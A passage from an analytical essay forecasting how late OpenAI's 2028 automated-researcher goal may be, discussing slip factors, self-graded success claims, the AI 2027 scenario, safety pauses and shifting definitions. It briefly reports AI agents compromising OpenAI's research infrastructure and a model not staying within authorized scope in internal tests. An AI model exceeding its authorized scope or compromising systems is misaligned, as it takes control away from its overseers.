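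The forecast also has to change as time passes without success. If the project hasn't succeeded by March 2028, the earliest 20% of outcomes are ruled out, and the median moves from March to July 2029. If it still hasn't succeeded by March 2029, half of the original outcomes are ruled out. The new median is the old 75% point, a factor of 1.8, or March 2030, so a project already a year late has a median wait of another year.

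The assumed spread matters as much as the median, because a wider spread makes both early success and a very long delay more likely. With a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the chance of being on time rises to 29%, but the 90% point moves from June 2031 to February 2033.

The distribution applies only if OpenAI eventually succeeds. As with other open-ended research, the forecast should also include a chance that this route never reaches the goal. If that chance were 20%, the probability of success by March 2028 would be 16%, and it would reach 50% in August 2029.

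### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies have a short record, and part of it favors OpenAI. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its research intern goal on time, "according to our measurements". If the claim is right, the slip factor is about 1.0.

OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. In July, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks.

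Other figures in OpenAI's post are less impressive. A human stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the definition includes tasks that take days. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. Neither fact disproves the claim, since human interns also need help and rarely plan the research. But running many agents for many hours is weaker evidence for the claim than finished research.

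Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. To see how much this matters, suppose that a company's targets are either reliable, with an 80% chance of being met on time, or unreliable, with a 20% chance, and that both seem equally likely at first. The company then has a 50% chance of meeting its first target on time. If an independent judge finds that it did, the chance that it meets the next one rises to 68%.

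Now suppose the company grades itself and declares success in half of the cases where a strict judge would not. A reliable company would then announce success 90% of the time and an unreliable one 60%. After one announced success, the chance of truly meeting the next target is only 56%. The numbers are invented, but a self-graded success should move the forecast less than an independently graded one.

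The intern is also weak evidence about 2028 because the researcher is a harder goal. A system that succeeds at well-defined tasks under human direction may still be unable to decide which questions are worth asking. A forecaster could reasonably raise the chance of meeting the March 2028 date from 20% to perhaps 25% or 30%, though nobody has enough data to justify a precise figure.

### The pace of AI 2027

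The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. The group later compared the scenario with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, then later put the figure at about 75%. If the pace stayed constant, the scenario's events would take 1/0.65 or 1/0.75 times as long as predicted, which gives slip factors of about 1.5 and 1.3.

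Those factors are close to the illustrative median of 1.4, and they are more relevant than figures for dams or nuclear plants because they are about AI. If both estimates cover the whole period since publication, progress between the two gradings must have been faster than 75% of the forecast pace.

But the group graded its own work, and the scenario was not the plan of a company with a factory to finish or a product to sell. The early part of the scenario is also easier to forecast than the later part, which depends on AI systems speeding up AI research. Events could catch up with the scenario if that speedup happened on schedule, but otherwise the later events could take much more than 1.5 times as long as predicted.

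### Delays for safety

A developer can also have a working system and decide not to release it. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorized.

People waiting to use the model face a delay of unknown length. But the release date is poor evidence of how quickly OpenAI can build capable systems, because the company had already built this one. For the 2028 target, it therefore matters whether "having" an automated researcher means using it inside the company or offering it to customers, because a safety decision could separate those two dates by months or years.

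Safety measures can slow the research too. After OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and for two weeks paused one kind of training on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August it restricted its Astra model further because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by another 59.2%. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline.

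A pause on one model therefore delays research by less than its full length, as long as researchers have other useful work. Even if OpenAI lost two full weeks every three months from September 2026 to March 2028, the total would be about 12 weeks, which would add only 0.1 to the slip factor. A long or open-ended pause could add more. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it can't sufficiently safeguard a system, so its 2028 target depends on safety work as well as technical progress.

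### Dates that already include a margin

A leader may know that projects run late and add time before announcing a date. Multiplying the announced time by a slip factor would then count some of the delay twice. Suppose that OpenAI's engineers expected to need 22 months and Altman added seven. Multiplying the original 22 months by 1.65 gives October 2028, a year earlier than multiplying the full 29 months.

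But the builders of nuclear plants and weapons also put reserves in their schedules, and their slip factors are measured against plans that include those reserves. A technology leader's date needs a smaller correction only if it includes a larger reserve than those plans do. There is little public evidence of larger reserves. If leaders routinely added enough time, they should meet at least half of their dates, but only about a quarter of the Kickstarter projects and a third of Musk's verifiable goals were on time.

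Some dates contain a generous margin. Musk's 2012 stock plan at Tesla set 20 milestones to reach by 2022, and Fortune (2016) reported that he had met 12 of them by April 2016. He received stock options for meeting the milestones, so he had a reason to prefer easy ones. When he announces a product to investors and customers, an early date is more useful to him. Because the same person can be cautious in one setting and optimistic in another, a forecaster should compare a new date with earlier dates of the same kind.

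Once a leader's own record is long enough, it should replace the general correction factor. OpenAI's record is too short, with only one success, which OpenAI graded itself. Musk's record is long enough to be useful, but only if his dates for car factories are treated separately from his dates for driverless cars.

### Goals that change before the deadline

Companies can meet a date by changing what they promised. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have one million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The service that began in Austin in June 2025 had about ten cars, each with a safety monitor in the front seat. Tesla was five years late if one counts the start of this service, but it has not reached its goal if one counts the million cars.

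OpenAI's 2028 goal already has several descriptions. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the company aimed for a "fully autonomous AI researcher" that could run independent research projects. In September 2026 OpenAI described a researcher that "can work under human supervision", while Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions. All three could describe the same system, because a supervised researcher may still choose its own questions. They also leave OpenAI plenty of room to decide in 2028 what counts, and Altman said at the outset that the company would "define what that means".

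The best protection is to write down a test before the deadline and stick to it. The test might require the system to choose a research question, work on it for a month without a person stepping in, and produce a result that outside researchers accept. A looser or stricter test is also fine if it suits the decision it will inform. A university deciding how many research assistants to train needs a different test from a regulator worried about loss of control.

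If OpenAI announces success in March 2028 with a system that fails the chosen test, the company will have met its own target with a slip factor of 1.0. Anyone using the test will still count the project as unfinished, and its slip factor will keep rising until a system passes.
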